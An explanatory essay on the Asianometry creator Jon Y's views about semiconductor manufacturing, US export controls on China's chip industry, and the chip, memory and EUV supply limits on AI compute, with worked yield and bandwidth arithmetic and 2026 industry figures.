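# Jon Y (Asianometry) on semiconductors, chip export controls and the compute behind AI

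## Who Jon Y is, how he works, and the chip terms his arguments use

Jon Y makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel and newsletter about the history and business of technology, especially semiconductors, the materials (chiefly silicon) used to make computer chips. He lives in Taiwan, home of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. AI developers need those chips for compute, the processing power used to train a model (build it from data) and to run it for users, which is called inference. Jon Y came to AI by covering chip factories and companies, and his arguments concern whether the United States can keep China from making advanced chips, what limits the supply of AI chips, and whether AI will earn enough to pay for them.

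The channel opened on 6 May 2017, according to VidIQ's *Asianometry YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), and at first showed parks and hikes in Taiwan. When Jon Y ran out of places to film, he turned to Taiwanese and Chinese history, and then to the rest of Asia after commenters told him to rename the channel "Chinanometry". He told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the Manifold podcast, that his early long videos drew little attention for three years, and that he took up semiconductors because people in Taipei cafes kept talking about TSMC. By about August 2026 the channel had 957,000 subscribers and 713 videos, according to OutlierKit's *Asianometry YouTube channel analysis*. In January 2025 the newsletter joined Stratechery Plus, a subscription bundle run by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Subscribers get a transcript and audio version of each video on the day it appears, and the videos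 stay free, as Jon Y explained in Asianometry's *An Interview with Stratechery; A New Start*.

When the newsletter joined Stratechery, the site counted 31 Asianometry videos on TSMC alone and a semiconductor "course" of 30. The videos closest to AI are *The Coming AI Chip Boom*, *How Nvidia Won AI* and *AI's Hardware Problem*. Another group, which covers how countries catch up in a hard technology or fail to, includes *India's Semiconductor Failure*, *How China Got the Bomb* and *Taiwan's DRAM Failure*. According to his summary on Podimo's *Asianometry* page, the last is about how Taiwanese companies lost two decades and billions of dollars trying to break into memory chips.

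### The interviews

Two long interviews are the fullest sources for his opinions on AI and export controls. The first is Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which hosts Fin and Luca recorded in early August 2023 with him as the only guest. In it, he says that he spends no time on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. Several of the hosts' lines appear under Jon Y's name in the transcript, including a garbled summary in which Nvidia accounts for 20% of TSMC's revenue, a figure he had just given for Apple. At another point he appears to say that TSMC has a monopoly on EUV machines, the most advanced printing tools for chips, but the rest of his answer makes clear that he meant the Dutch toolmaker ASML.

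In the second, from October 2024, Dwarkesh Patel talks to Jon Y and Dylan Patel together. Dylan Patel (no relation to the host) runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production and data centres, and he supplies nearly all the numbers in the conversation. He is much more bullish on AI than Jon Y. A few speaker labels are wrong here too, and because the guests finish each other's thoughts, it is easy to credit one with the other's claim.

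His shorter interviews cover some things the longer ones don't. In December 2022 he joined Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, on Jordan Schneider's *ChinaTalk* podcast to discuss learning about semiconductors, in an episode titled *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*. He answered written questions, some about Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers, for Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*, apparently in 2024. He gives his best account of how a chip is made in Stratechery's interview *About YouTube and Making Semiconductors* (20 January 2025), which is also the latest interview in which he discusses China's prospects at any length. He seems to be the "Jon" in a June 2025 episode of *ChinaTalk* that covers Intel's chief executive and AI salaries, among other topics. The most recent interview found is TaiwanPlus' *Asianometry’s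 Jon Breaks Down Taiwan and TSMC’s Semiconductor Journey*, apparently from November 2025, which touches on AI hype. He kept releasing videos through 2026, but his long spoken arguments about AI and China are now two to four years old, and much has happened since.

### How he works, and what he says he doesn't know

Jon Y starts researching a subject with an article or blog post, then moves on to scientific papers and finally textbooks. At the library he takes the biggest textbook first, reads the opening chapters, and swaps it for another if he can't follow it. He told Hear This Idea that for a video on superconductors, materials that carry current with no resistance, he read about 30 papers and three textbooks, cramming over a weekend. He scripts every word, collecting pictures and charts as he writes, then records and edits in about three hours. In 2024 he said he made two videos a week,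 writing both at once. VidIQ and OutlierKit counts suggest he has since slowed to about three every two weeks.

This makes him good at explaining how a process came to exist and who paid for it. He once wrote research for investors, and he told Hsu that the valuations bored him. He liked the initiation report, the long company history that a bank writes when it first covers a stock, and an Asianometry video is more or less a 20-minute version of one. A few days with textbooks is less useful for learning what a particular fab produced last quarter, and he told Dwarkesh Patel that he feels like a fraud when Dylan Patel starts talking about monthly wafer counts.

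His sources and YouTube's incentives also bear on his arguments about China. In 2022 he told Schneider that he found technical papers in Chinese very hard to read and relied a lot on companies' English slides, though by 2025 he was reading Chinese chip textbooks and thought their authors knew the material well. YouTube pays by views, and he has noticed that "calling out a country" still draws an audience. The hosts of Hear This Idea remarked that many of his most popular videos explain why some country didn't achieve something. Anyone who uses his histories for lessons about catching up is therefore working from a sample with many failures, though that doesn't make the histories wrong.

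When Dwarkesh Patel asked how anyone keeps up with the field, Jon Y said, "Nobody knows the whole stack," meaning all the layers of technology from raw chemicals to the finished chip. He did not think he knew it either. He said a leading etching specialist had praised his grasp of lithography, while people in lithography had complimented him on packaging. Such praise should be treated with caution, because each expert was vouching for work outside their own field. Knowledge is divided this way across the industry, where engineers spend whole careers on one step and much of what they know passes from master to apprentice without reaching print.

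### One AI chip, from design to data centre

The processors Nvidia sells for AI do a huge amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying numbers and adding up the results, on thousands of small cores working side by side. Dylan Patel said Nvidia's Blackwell chip, new in 2024, has more than 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the arithmetic.

Nvidia has no factory, so it sends its chip designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry makes them in a fab, which Jon Y says is just a fancy word for a factory. TSMC is a foundry that sells no chips of its own, while Samsung makes both its own and other companies' chips, and Intel has mostly made its own. He points out that foundries make it easier for newcomers to enter the industry, since a startup that raises about $200 million can have TSMC build its chip on the same process Nvidia used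 for the A100, an earlier AI processor.

The customer also picks a node, meaning a generation of the manufacturing process. Names like 7nm and 3nm suggest a size in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the number did once refer to a distance on the chip. After the industry turned the transistor on its side, in a design called FinFET, that measurement stopped tracking how good the process was, but companies kept lowering the number in the name. Jon Y calls the result "a marketing term". TSMC's 2nm generation is N2, and the next is A16, named in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre). *TSMC A16 takes center stage at VLSI 2026* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that A16 was targeted for mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026.

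Chipmaking starts with a wafer, the disc of silicon on which the fab makes many chips at once. A supplier melts very pure silicon, dips in a seed crystal, draws out a long cylinder and slices it into wafers. Jon Y told Stratechery that silicon is not the best semiconductor by most electrical measures, but that it grows into big crystals that slice well, and that its oxide protects the transistors from contamination.

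The fab then builds the chip up in layers, running through much the same cycle each time:

1. Deposition lays a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. A machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that comes almost entirely from Japanese companies.
3. Lithography prints the pattern, by shining light through or off a mask (the plate that carries the design) onto the photoresist.
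4. Etching cuts the printed pattern into the film beneath.

At some stages the fab also fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. People outside the industry often conflate lithography and etching, as Hsu does when he introduces the subject. Jon Y separates them because he thinks lithography gets too much attention and etching too little.

Lithography comes in two main kinds. DUV, or deep ultraviolet, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in its most advanced machines. EUV, or extreme ultraviolet, uses 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer patterns. ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, while Canon and Nikon also sell DUV. Even a leading-edge chip needs EUV for only a few of its finest layers, and Jon Y roughly estimates that DUV handles 80 or 90% of the work. He and his fellow guest Dylan Patel give very different figures for lithography's share of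 costs, though they may be measuring different things. In 2023 Jon Y put it at 40 to 50% of the value of the equipment, and a year later Patel put it at 25 to 30% of the cost of making a chip.

His step counts also vary. He told Hsu that a 3nm process has about 80 mask layers at 15 to 20 steps each, or 1,200 to 1,600 steps in total. He told Stratechery that the same generation takes 700 or 800. Either way, having so many steps makes it hard to keep up the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the final yield is $p^n$. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that 1,000 steps at 98 or 99% each would still give a 40% yield. His arithmetic was wrong, but the correct figure if anything strengthens his point, since $0.99^{1000}$ is about 0.00004, or four good chips in every hundred thousand. A 40% yield over 1,000 steps requires a success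 rate of about 99.9% per step.

With the transistors in place, the fab repeats the cycle to add the wiring, up to 15 layers of metal by Dylan Patel's count. The wires were aluminium until their resistance began to delay signals. The industry then moved to copper, which leaches into silicon unless a lining holds it in. IBM worked out the lining and the rest of the industry copied it. Jon Y likes this example because it shows that the broad idea spreads, through conferences and people changing jobs, while each company keeps the fine detail of its own version secret. He told Asian Century Stocks that lithography machines are like ovens in a kitchen, and that the recipe and the cooks set one chipmaker apart from another.

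Workers test the finished wafer and cut it into separate chips, or dies. Packaging then mounts each die in a component with connections to the outside. This is demanding for an AI processor because the package must also hold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Memory chips and logic chips, which do the calculating, have different markets, and AI needs a lot of both. A model consists of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the processor must keep fetching them from memory as it works.

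The packaged chip goes into a server in a data centre, where thousands of processors work together to train a model or answer users' requests. A phone chip has to be small and use little battery power. Jon Y notes that most of those limits don't apply to a data-centre chip, so its designers can focus on speed and parallel work.

American export controls restrict what companies may sell to China at two points in this sequence. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips, including the A100, and it meant to refuse most applications. The same rules covered American tools and expertise for Chinese fabs making logic chips at roughly 14 or 16nm and below, or memory chips past set thresholds. Dylan Patel thinks the rules were aimed at AI from the start and used chips as the means. Jon Y doubts that the rules can stop China's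 chip industry from advancing.

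## Whether export controls can stop China's chip industry

Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2024 that stopping the Chinese chip industry from progressing is "basically impossible". The parts of his argument are scattered through the interview. Engineers who know how to make advanced chips take that knowledge with them when they move to other companies and countries. The Chinese government "believes in the primacy of semiconductor manufacturing", and he thinks it does so now more than ever. Lithography is also only one of many processes in chipmaking, so if China can't buy the best lithography machines, its engineers will work around the gap by developing other techniques.

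I think that's a good argument that China will keep making better chips, but a much weaker one that it will catch up. In earlier interviews, Jon Y himself gave several reasons why countries in China's position usually fail to catch up.

### Engineers who changed sides

Jon Y's main evidence about know-how comes from the careers of two men. Richard Chang ran the Taiwanese chipmaker Worldwide Semiconductor and sold it to TSMC. He stayed for eight or nine months, then left for Shanghai, partly because he was fervently religious and wanted to bring religion to China. A "conga line" of Taiwanese engineers followed him. Chang founded SMIC there, now China's leading foundry, as Jon Y had told Hsu in 2022.

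Liang Mong Song was one of TSMC's top researchers, with nearly 300 patents. Jon Y says Liang lost a contest to run research and development, then went to Samsung and took a group of TSMC engineers with him. He told Samsung to drop its gradual plans and go straight for the leading edge, and Samsung won back much of Apple's business. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, responded with the "Nightingale Army", a night shift of researchers who kept development going around the clock for a year or two until TSMC finished its FinFET process and passed Samsung. TSMC also sued Liang over trade secrets. After Samsung parted with him, Liang went to SMIC, which Dylan Patel says then caught up very quickly.

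A more recent case also supports Jon Y. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) cites people inside China's state-backed EUV project who said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

But Jon Y thinks hiring has limits. He told Hsu that a few senior researchers can change a company's fortunes, while most hires from a famous chipmaker bring mainly its name. He also doubted that anyone would outbid TSMC on pay, whereas Dylan Patel thinks poaching its staff is easy because TSMC doesn't pay much. Jon Y says the industry has compartmentalized knowledge more since Liang's time, so each person who leaves takes less of it. He told Dwarkesh Patel that East Germany and the Soviet Union had a "conveyor belt of secrets" from the West but never learned to mass-produce chips. He thought Huawei must have something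 they lacked, and guessed it was the company's punishing work culture.

### Working around EUV

A fab without EUV can expose the same layer several times with DUV light to print a finer pattern than one exposure could. TSMC made its first 7nm chips this way, and SMIC has since done the same. Dylan Patel adds that Huawei can make up for weaker chips by joining several small dies into one processor or by moving sooner to optical links between processors. So Jon Y is right that lithography is not a "linchpin", if that means a part whose removal would halt the whole industry.

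Export controls may still limit how advanced China's chips can get. Jon Y agreed with Hsu in 2022 that 7nm production on DUV was possible but couldn't compete with EUV on cost. Using DUV gets harder below 7nm. AI Futures Project says SMIC has been trying to reach 5nm but apparently hasn't achieved viable yields, while TSMC, which started 7nm production in 2018, now makes 2nm chips.

Extra exposures add steps, and every step lowers the yield a little. The numbers in Jon Y's 40% example were wrong. Dylan Patel then said that even "six sigma" perfection over 10,000 steps gives a terrible yield, which is also wrong, because six sigma conventionally means 3.4 failures per million, and that would leave a yield of about 97%.

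The point about compounding survives, and some made-up but plausible numbers show how it works in both directions:

$$0.9991^{1000} \approx 0.41 \qquad 0.9991^{1300} \approx 0.31 \qquad 0.99955^{1000} \approx 0.64$$

Adding 300 steps of the same quality cuts the yield from 41% to 31%. Halving the failure rate at each of the original 1,000 steps raises it from 41% to 64%. Without EUV, a Chinese fab therefore gets fewer working chips from each wafer, but its engineers can make up much of the loss with practice. This fits Jon Y's remark to Hsu that China is "really good at hammering at stuff until it finally works".

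### Who buys the chips

In 2023 Jon Y gave Hear This Idea a general account of why newcomers to the chip industry fail. They need someone to teach them, the competition is fierce, and the leaders keep improving. His example was Rapidus, a Japanese company that aims to make 2nm chips in 2027. By then, he said, TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have been at 2nm for a year or two. Few customers will spend hundreds of millions of dollars designing a chip for a process that is already old, so the newcomer is left with an expensive factory and too little work. India's plan to start at 28nm is technically easier, but he asked who would buy the "probably pretty bad" chips it made while learning. TSMC doesn't have this problem because its customers pay it to improve.

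Chang and Liang met the need for a teacher, but in 2022 Jon Y thought China was also short of customers. He told Hsu that its domestic market wasn't big enough, that Chinese shoppers would choose the better product over the patriotic one, and that "you don't have an industry if there's no one to buy your stuff". For years, TSMC's Chinese fabs had also taken the profit out of SMIC's market.

Export controls have given Chinese AI companies a reason to buy worse AI chips at home. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and later restricted what Nvidia could sell in China. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect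 domestic chips to reach that share. This protected market solves the customer problem that Jon Y described, but it doesn't make Chinese chipmakers learn faster, and TSMC hasn't slowed down.

Lithography machines are a more awkward case because Chinese fabs can still buy some foreign ones. AI Futures Project notes that SMEE, a state-backed toolmaker founded in 2002, has sold almost none of its 90nm machines, since fabs that can get an ASML machine make more good chips with it. Domestic makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools, however, sold far more once controls began to have an effect. So a partial ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers only for the items it covers. Dylan Patel made a similar complaint to Dwarkesh Patel, saying that Washington keeps restricting one or two parts of the supply chain at a time, which shows China what to make next. He thought the United States should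 either restrict the whole supply chain or leave it alone.

AI Futures Project says the third phase of China's national chip fund aims to spend $48 billion, with lithography as an explicit target. Jon Y told Hsu that a government can easily show commitment during a shortage, but that the real test comes in a glut, when the same money could go to pensions or healthcare. AI chips are still scarce, so Beijing hasn't had to make that choice.

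### Two tests of success

When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SMIC's poor yields meant the controls had worked, Jon Y answered, "Success means they stop. They're not stopping." Hardly any trade restriction could meet that standard against a large country with money and engineers, so the controls' failure to meet it shows little about how well they work. A few minutes earlier he had been more careful, and wouldn't call the controls a failure without knowing "what are we trying to achieve".

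Dylan Patel thinks the export controls aim to keep China from having better AI than the United States, which means keeping it behind in the number and quality of its AI chips. By this test, low yields at SMIC count as a partial success for the controls, even if the company never gives up.

He also judged the chip rule and the tool rule separately. The 2022 chip rule was flawed because Nvidia could reduce the speed of the links between chips and sell China a processor that was otherwise excellent. When the Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023, he called the new version "near perfect" in a discussion with Jon Y and others that Pagoda Capital News (2023) published as *New Export Controls!*. He was much harsher about the tool rule. It was meant to hold China at about 14nm, yet SMIC could still import ASML's 1980i, the DUV machine TSMC had used for 7nm. In the third quarter of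 2023, 46% of ASML's sales went to China. Jon Y sensibly asked how much of that was for Taiwanese-owned fabs there, but nobody present could answer.

A year later, Dylan Patel still thought the chip rule was working and that smugglers could move only small quantities. In 2023 he had predicted that a worthwhile "China version" of an Nvidia chip would be very hard to make, but by 2024 he was counting more than a million such chips a year, mostly the weakened H20. He considered their performance low enough to be "kind of fair". The tool rule covered only certain SMIC sites. He said SMIC was importing dozens of machines to Beijing, supposedly for 28nm chips, and preparing to make 5nm chips with them.

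The next round of rules targeted some of these gaps. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* counts sixteen organisations placed under the tightest restrictions, including fabs linked to Huawei and subsidiaries of SMIC. ChinaTalk shared Dylan Patel's view of the 2023 update, writing at the time that it had closed the main loopholes for AI processors but that the controls weren't slowing Chinese chipmaking.

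### Pooling the chips

Even a country with fewer chips could train one very large model if it put them all in the same place. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that China was getting over a million Nvidia processors a year, while the largest American training clusters had about 100,000. No Chinese company had a cluster that big, and the country's best models seemed to come from a cluster of 10,000 to 16,000 processors. He argued that if Beijing gave all the processors to a single developer, that developer could match any one American lab in 2025 or 2026, and that electricity wouldn't be an obstacle because China adds generating capacity so quickly.

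He put the stock of Huawei's Ascend 910B, a domestic AI processor, at 600,000 chips, each doing about 400 trillion operations a second, or $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ together. If 40% of that went to useful work, a generous assumption for so many chips on one job, a training run of $10^{27}$ operations, the size Dwarkesh Patel asked about, would take roughly four months. The $10^{28}$ run that Dylan Patel thought could follow would take more than three years on the same chips, so it would need far more of them.

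Jon Y didn't dispute the arithmetic, but he worried that a project everything depends on becomes "a single point of failure". A giant cluster attracts attention, and a foreign government might slip in malware that quietly ruins a training run. Beijing might also put "an idiot bureaucrat at the top", who would spend his time on politics.

Dylan Patel wasn't convinced about the malware, since operators could cut the cluster off from outside networks. He largely accepted the management problem. Separate labs try different ideas and find ways to use less compute, and a national project might stifle a company like DeepSeek, which was doing impressive work without obvious state help. Jon Y's objection is strongest here, because pooling gives one run more compute but reduces the experiments that show how to use it well.

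### What China could make by late 2026

Export controls have not stopped China from developing its own chipmaking tools. In July 2026 a Shanghai state-owned company called Aishengna began producing immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a rival linked to Huawei, so Beijing has chosen to pool its efforts, at least in lithography. China also has a prototype EUV machine, though it is years from production. Chinese companies are further along in other tools. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, though this is a fairly weak comparison because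 KLA mostly makes inspection equipment.

Aishengna plans only about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML makes 130 a year by James's count. Dylan Patel said in 2024 that SMIC's Shanghai fab had 45 to 50 high-end immersion machines and could process up to 60,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, Aishengna's first 25 machines would support about 30,000 wafers a month if they were as good as ASML's, but The Straits Times' source says they are far from that good.

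AI Futures Project tried to estimate how long the rest will take from ASML's history. One method takes the time the industry needed to get from its first DUV research machine to commercial 7nm production and adds it to the date China began. The other matches China's latest prototype to an old ASML model and counts the years ASML needed from there. Both put large-scale 7nm production on Chinese DUV machines around the mid-2030s, and EUV in the late 2030s or later. The forecasters acknowledge that one company's history is thin evidence. China already knows which designs worked and has ASML veterans to help, but its suppliers are weaker. The Aishengna news came a month after the forecast and doesn't contradict it, because the forecast counts only commercial production at scale.

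Huawei's AI chips show the same mix of progress and shortage. At its September 2026 conference, the company brought forward the release of the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters of a year and admitted that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Memory is another constraint. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source.

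Estimates of Chinese output also need care. In 2024, Dylan Patel estimated that SMIC could run 25,000 to 35,000 7nm wafers a month and get 50 to 80 good AI chips from each. At those rates, SMIC could make 600,000 Ascends in less than half a month. He explained the gap by saying that most wafers went into Huawei phones. That is plausible, but his yield estimate may also have been too high.

The controls have failed by Jon Y's test, and the Chinese machines now reaching fabs are the best evidence for his view. The controls look more successful by Dylan Patel's test, because at the end of 2026 China is still short of AI chips, the memory that goes with them and the machines to make more. A 90% share of the Chinese market would show that Chinese companies had replaced Nvidia, but not that they had made up the missing volume. The controls also didn't cause the whole gap. SMEE struggled for years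 while Chinese fabs were free to buy ASML's DUV machines, so China would probably be behind in lithography even without the controls.

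## What limits the supply of AI chips

Chinese fabs can't buy the best chipmaking machines. Nvidia and Google are short of AI chips too, even though they can have their chips made on those machines. In 2023, the podcast Hear This Idea asked Jon Y whether anything fundamental would stop the computing power used to train AI from growing another hundredfold or more. He said that "the only thing the semiconductor industry wants is money". He thought TSMC, Samsung and Intel would keep finding ways to deliver for another 10 or 20 years if the money was there.

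### Who pays for the next node

A foundry spends a great deal on a new node before it sells a single wafer, first on years of research and then on a fab full of new machines. If that fixed cost is $F$, the foundry sells $N$ wafers, and processing each one costs a further $v$, the average cost of a wafer is

$$\frac{F}{N} + v$$

To take invented numbers, a fixed cost of $30 billion adds $10,000 to each wafer if the foundry sells three million, and $30,000 if it sells one million. The foundry's customers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A chip design that costs $500 million adds $5 to each of 100 million phones. Spread over a million AI processors, it adds $500 to each, which hardly matters for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

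A node needs at least one very large buyer who commits early. Jon Y says Intel once played this role and paid for changes such as the move to copper wiring. Apple and Huawei were later the lead customers for TSMC's newest nodes. He thinks TSMC preferred having both, but American sanctions on Huawei left only Apple. In 2023 he said the industry's big worry was that Apple would one day decide its chips were good enough.

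A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that N2, TSMC's 2nm generation, was economically "a monstrosity that doesn't make sense" and shouldn't exist without the concentrated spending of about five companies. After TSMC showed that a foundry could work, companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Japan and elsewhere opened their own. Each new node cost more, so a foundry needed profit from more customers to pay for it, and eventually the market had room for very few foundries. He then clarified that he meant that at some point the next node won't be economically possible, and that he wasn't referring to N2 in particular.

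"Doesn't make sense" is too strong, because five rich customers can be a good business. But his argument shows that the business is fragile, since losing one or two of them could leave the next node with too few customers. Dylan Patel partly supported him in the same conversation. Apple had moved only half of its iPhone volume to 3nm when that node arrived, and Patel thought that the phone industry was running out of money for further steps and that AI rescued the next node.

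Money and physics are also harder to separate than Jon Y's argument suggests, because physics is making each move to a smaller process more expensive and less useful. By Dylan Patel's figures, going from 5nm to 3nm packs in only about 30% more logic, doesn't shrink the memory on the chip at all, and saves about 20% of the power per transistor.

### An AI company in Apple's place

TSMC and its customers can evidently still afford the next node. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of the company's October earnings call. That is about 50% more than the $40–42 billion it expected to spend in 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). TSMC said it was too early to give a figure for 2027, but analysts' average forecast is about $75 billion. TSMC also expects A14, the node after A16,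 to be bigger than N2, with more customers helping to develop it than N2 had at the same stage.

TSMC is already getting through N2's expensive first months. N2 supplied 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), and 8% in the third. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a small fall in gross margin, from 67.7% to 66.4%, to those extra shipments. Today's customers can apparently support the expense of N2 without much trouble.

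In 2023 Jon Y saw AI as a smaller business than the iPhone, and asked why Nvidia hadn't become one of TSMC's big customers alongside Apple. When asked on the podcast Hear This Idea what would change his mind about the pace of AI progress, he said he would take notice if an AI company publicly became the exclusive launch customer for TSMC's N3 or N2 process, or a later one.

Most of this has since happened. In March 2026, Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that Nvidia was now TSMC's largest customer. Apple still had most of the N2 wafers for 2026, but it no longer had exclusive early use of the node, because AMD was preparing an AI processor on N2 in the same period. Dylan Patel said the first A16 customer would be an AI company, not Apple. He didn't name the company or say whether it would have exclusive use of the node for a while,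 so the sign Jon Y described hasn't quite appeared in that form.

The sign was a demanding one because a new process leaves more defects on each wafer, and a small phone chip is more likely to escape them than a large AI processor. Phone makers therefore have a technical reason to go first. AI companies' willingness to take the risk now is strong evidence that they will pay a lot, but weaker evidence that they will earn the money back.

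Jon Y also said in 2023 that high-performance computing brought in about 7% of TSMC's revenue, compared with 20% from Apple. The 7% makes much more sense for AI chips alone, which is how one of the hosts restated it a moment later. TSMC's "high-performance computing" category also includes ordinary processors for PCs and servers. Webull puts the category's share at 57% in the third quarter of 2025, and it can hardly have grown that much from 7% in two years.

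Jon Y used the 7% to argue that AI had plenty of room to grow. He thought TSMC could supply perhaps ten times as many AI chips by adding capacity and serving different customers, which would end talk of a shortage. Much of that room has since gone. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. If TSMC stopped making phone chips and moved all that business to high-performance computing, that category would grow by less than a third. Jon Y was right that TSMC would shift towards AI, but he badly underestimated demand.

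### Why processors wait for memory

Jon Y said in 2023 that he didn't see many other technical bottlenecks, and that memory was the main one. Fetching a model's weights from a separate chip takes time and power. He said the dream would be one enormous chip that holds the whole model next to the logic, though it probably wouldn't be economical. In 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he would work on memory if he were starting a chip business. He thought ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, had stopped advancing technically, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) exists because of DRAM's limits.

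A worked example shows how large the imbalance can be. Nvidia's H100 holds 80 GB of memory, reads it at about 3.35 TB a second, and does roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose it runs a model with 70 GB of weights. At two bytes each, that is 35 billion weights. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip reads every weight once and does about two operations with each:

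$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{3350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 21\ \text{ms} \qquad\qquad \frac{2 \times 35 \times 10^{9}}{10^{15}\ \text{per second}} = 0.07\ \text{ms}$$

The arithmetic takes about 1/300 of the time, so the expensive part of the chip is idle the rest of the time. A chip with ten times the computing speed and the same memory would still produce only about 48 tokens a second.

Operators get round this by batching, or serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once for the whole batch. If reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, a step for $B$ users takes the longer of 21 ms for reading and $0.07B$ ms for arithmetic. Adding users therefore takes almost no extra time until the batch reaches about 300, when the chip could produce more than 14,000 tokens a second and arithmetic becomes the limit.

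The chip can't fit 300 users because it also has to store intermediate results for each conversation, known as the KV cache. It reads this cache again for every new token. The weights leave only 10 GB free, so if each conversation needs half a gigabyte, there is room for 20 users. Each step then takes 24 ms to read all 80 GB but only 1.4 ms for the arithmetic, so memory is still the bottleneck. Long conversations make the problem worse because they need a bigger cache. Companies therefore split a model across many chips, and Dylan Patel says that DeepSeek served its model on 160 at a time.

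Jon Y's claim is therefore strongest for inference, which in 2023 he expected to take most of the computing. It is weaker for training, which processes many tokens together and so does more arithmetic each time the chip reads the weights. But Chip Chatter's *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions* roughly estimates that even in training, developers use only 40% of an H100's arithmetic capacity.

### The shortage of 2026

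Jon Y was talking about how fast a processor can read its memory, but by 2026 buyers had the more basic problem of getting any memory at all. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November that prices had risen "six, seven times" and that even buyers willing to pay might not get supply (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). Micron, an American memory maker, took in $54.23 billion in one quarter, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, at a gross margin of 87%.

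The two problems have a common cause. HBM is fast because it connects to the processor through a very wide set of wires, but a wafer of HBM stores only a third or a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead, Dylan Patel said that one stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 TB a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same length of the processor's edge delivers 64 to 128 GB a second. Switching would yield more bits per wafer, but the processors would spend even longer waiting for data. So AI companies keep buying HBM, and each gigabyte of it uses wafers that could have made three or four gigabytes for phones and laptops. Dylan Patel estimated that higher memory prices would add about $150 to the cost of making an iPhone, and he expected makers of cheap phones to cut production much more than Apple.

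This is also the best evidence for Jon Y's view that money comes first. Dylan Patel says memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Demand from AI then took about a year to raise prices, the companies took another three to six months to start building, and a fab takes two years to build. The money has now arrived, but Micron's first new fab in Idaho isn't due to start producing wafers until around the middle of 2027.

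Dylan Patel's 2026 ranking of bottlenecks centres on this delay. Packaging and electricity each looked like the main limit in earlier years, but companies can expand both fairly quickly, and Amazon has built a data centre in eight months. He thinks the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027, for both logic and memory chips, is clean rooms, the dust-free halls where fabs keep their machines. He expects the tightest limit to be ASML's EUV machines by 2028 or 2029.

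He estimates that the chips for one gigawatt of data centre need about two million passes through an EUV machine, counting both logic and memory. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to some 590,000 passes a year. Supplying one gigawatt a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. ASML makes around 70 machines a year and might reach 100 by 2030, when the world would have about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

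Those three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion, so price is plainly not what holds ASML back. Its suppliers rely on small numbers of very specialised workers and have been through enough slumps to distrust a boom. Jon Y noticed the same caution in 2023, when TSMC said it couldn't be sure that demand from AI would last, much as it had once said about Bitcoin miners. His claim should be amended to say that chipmakers will build if they expect the money to keep coming, and that they need to believe this two or more years before anyone gets the chips. He was closer to this in 2024, when he called 2026 and 2027 the critical point at which the industry would have to be convinced.

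### The energy used to make a chip

When asked on the Hear This Idea podcast whether electricity would hold AI back, Jon Y said he worried more about the power needed to make chips than the power needed to run them. He believed that about 70% of a chip's total energy use goes into production.

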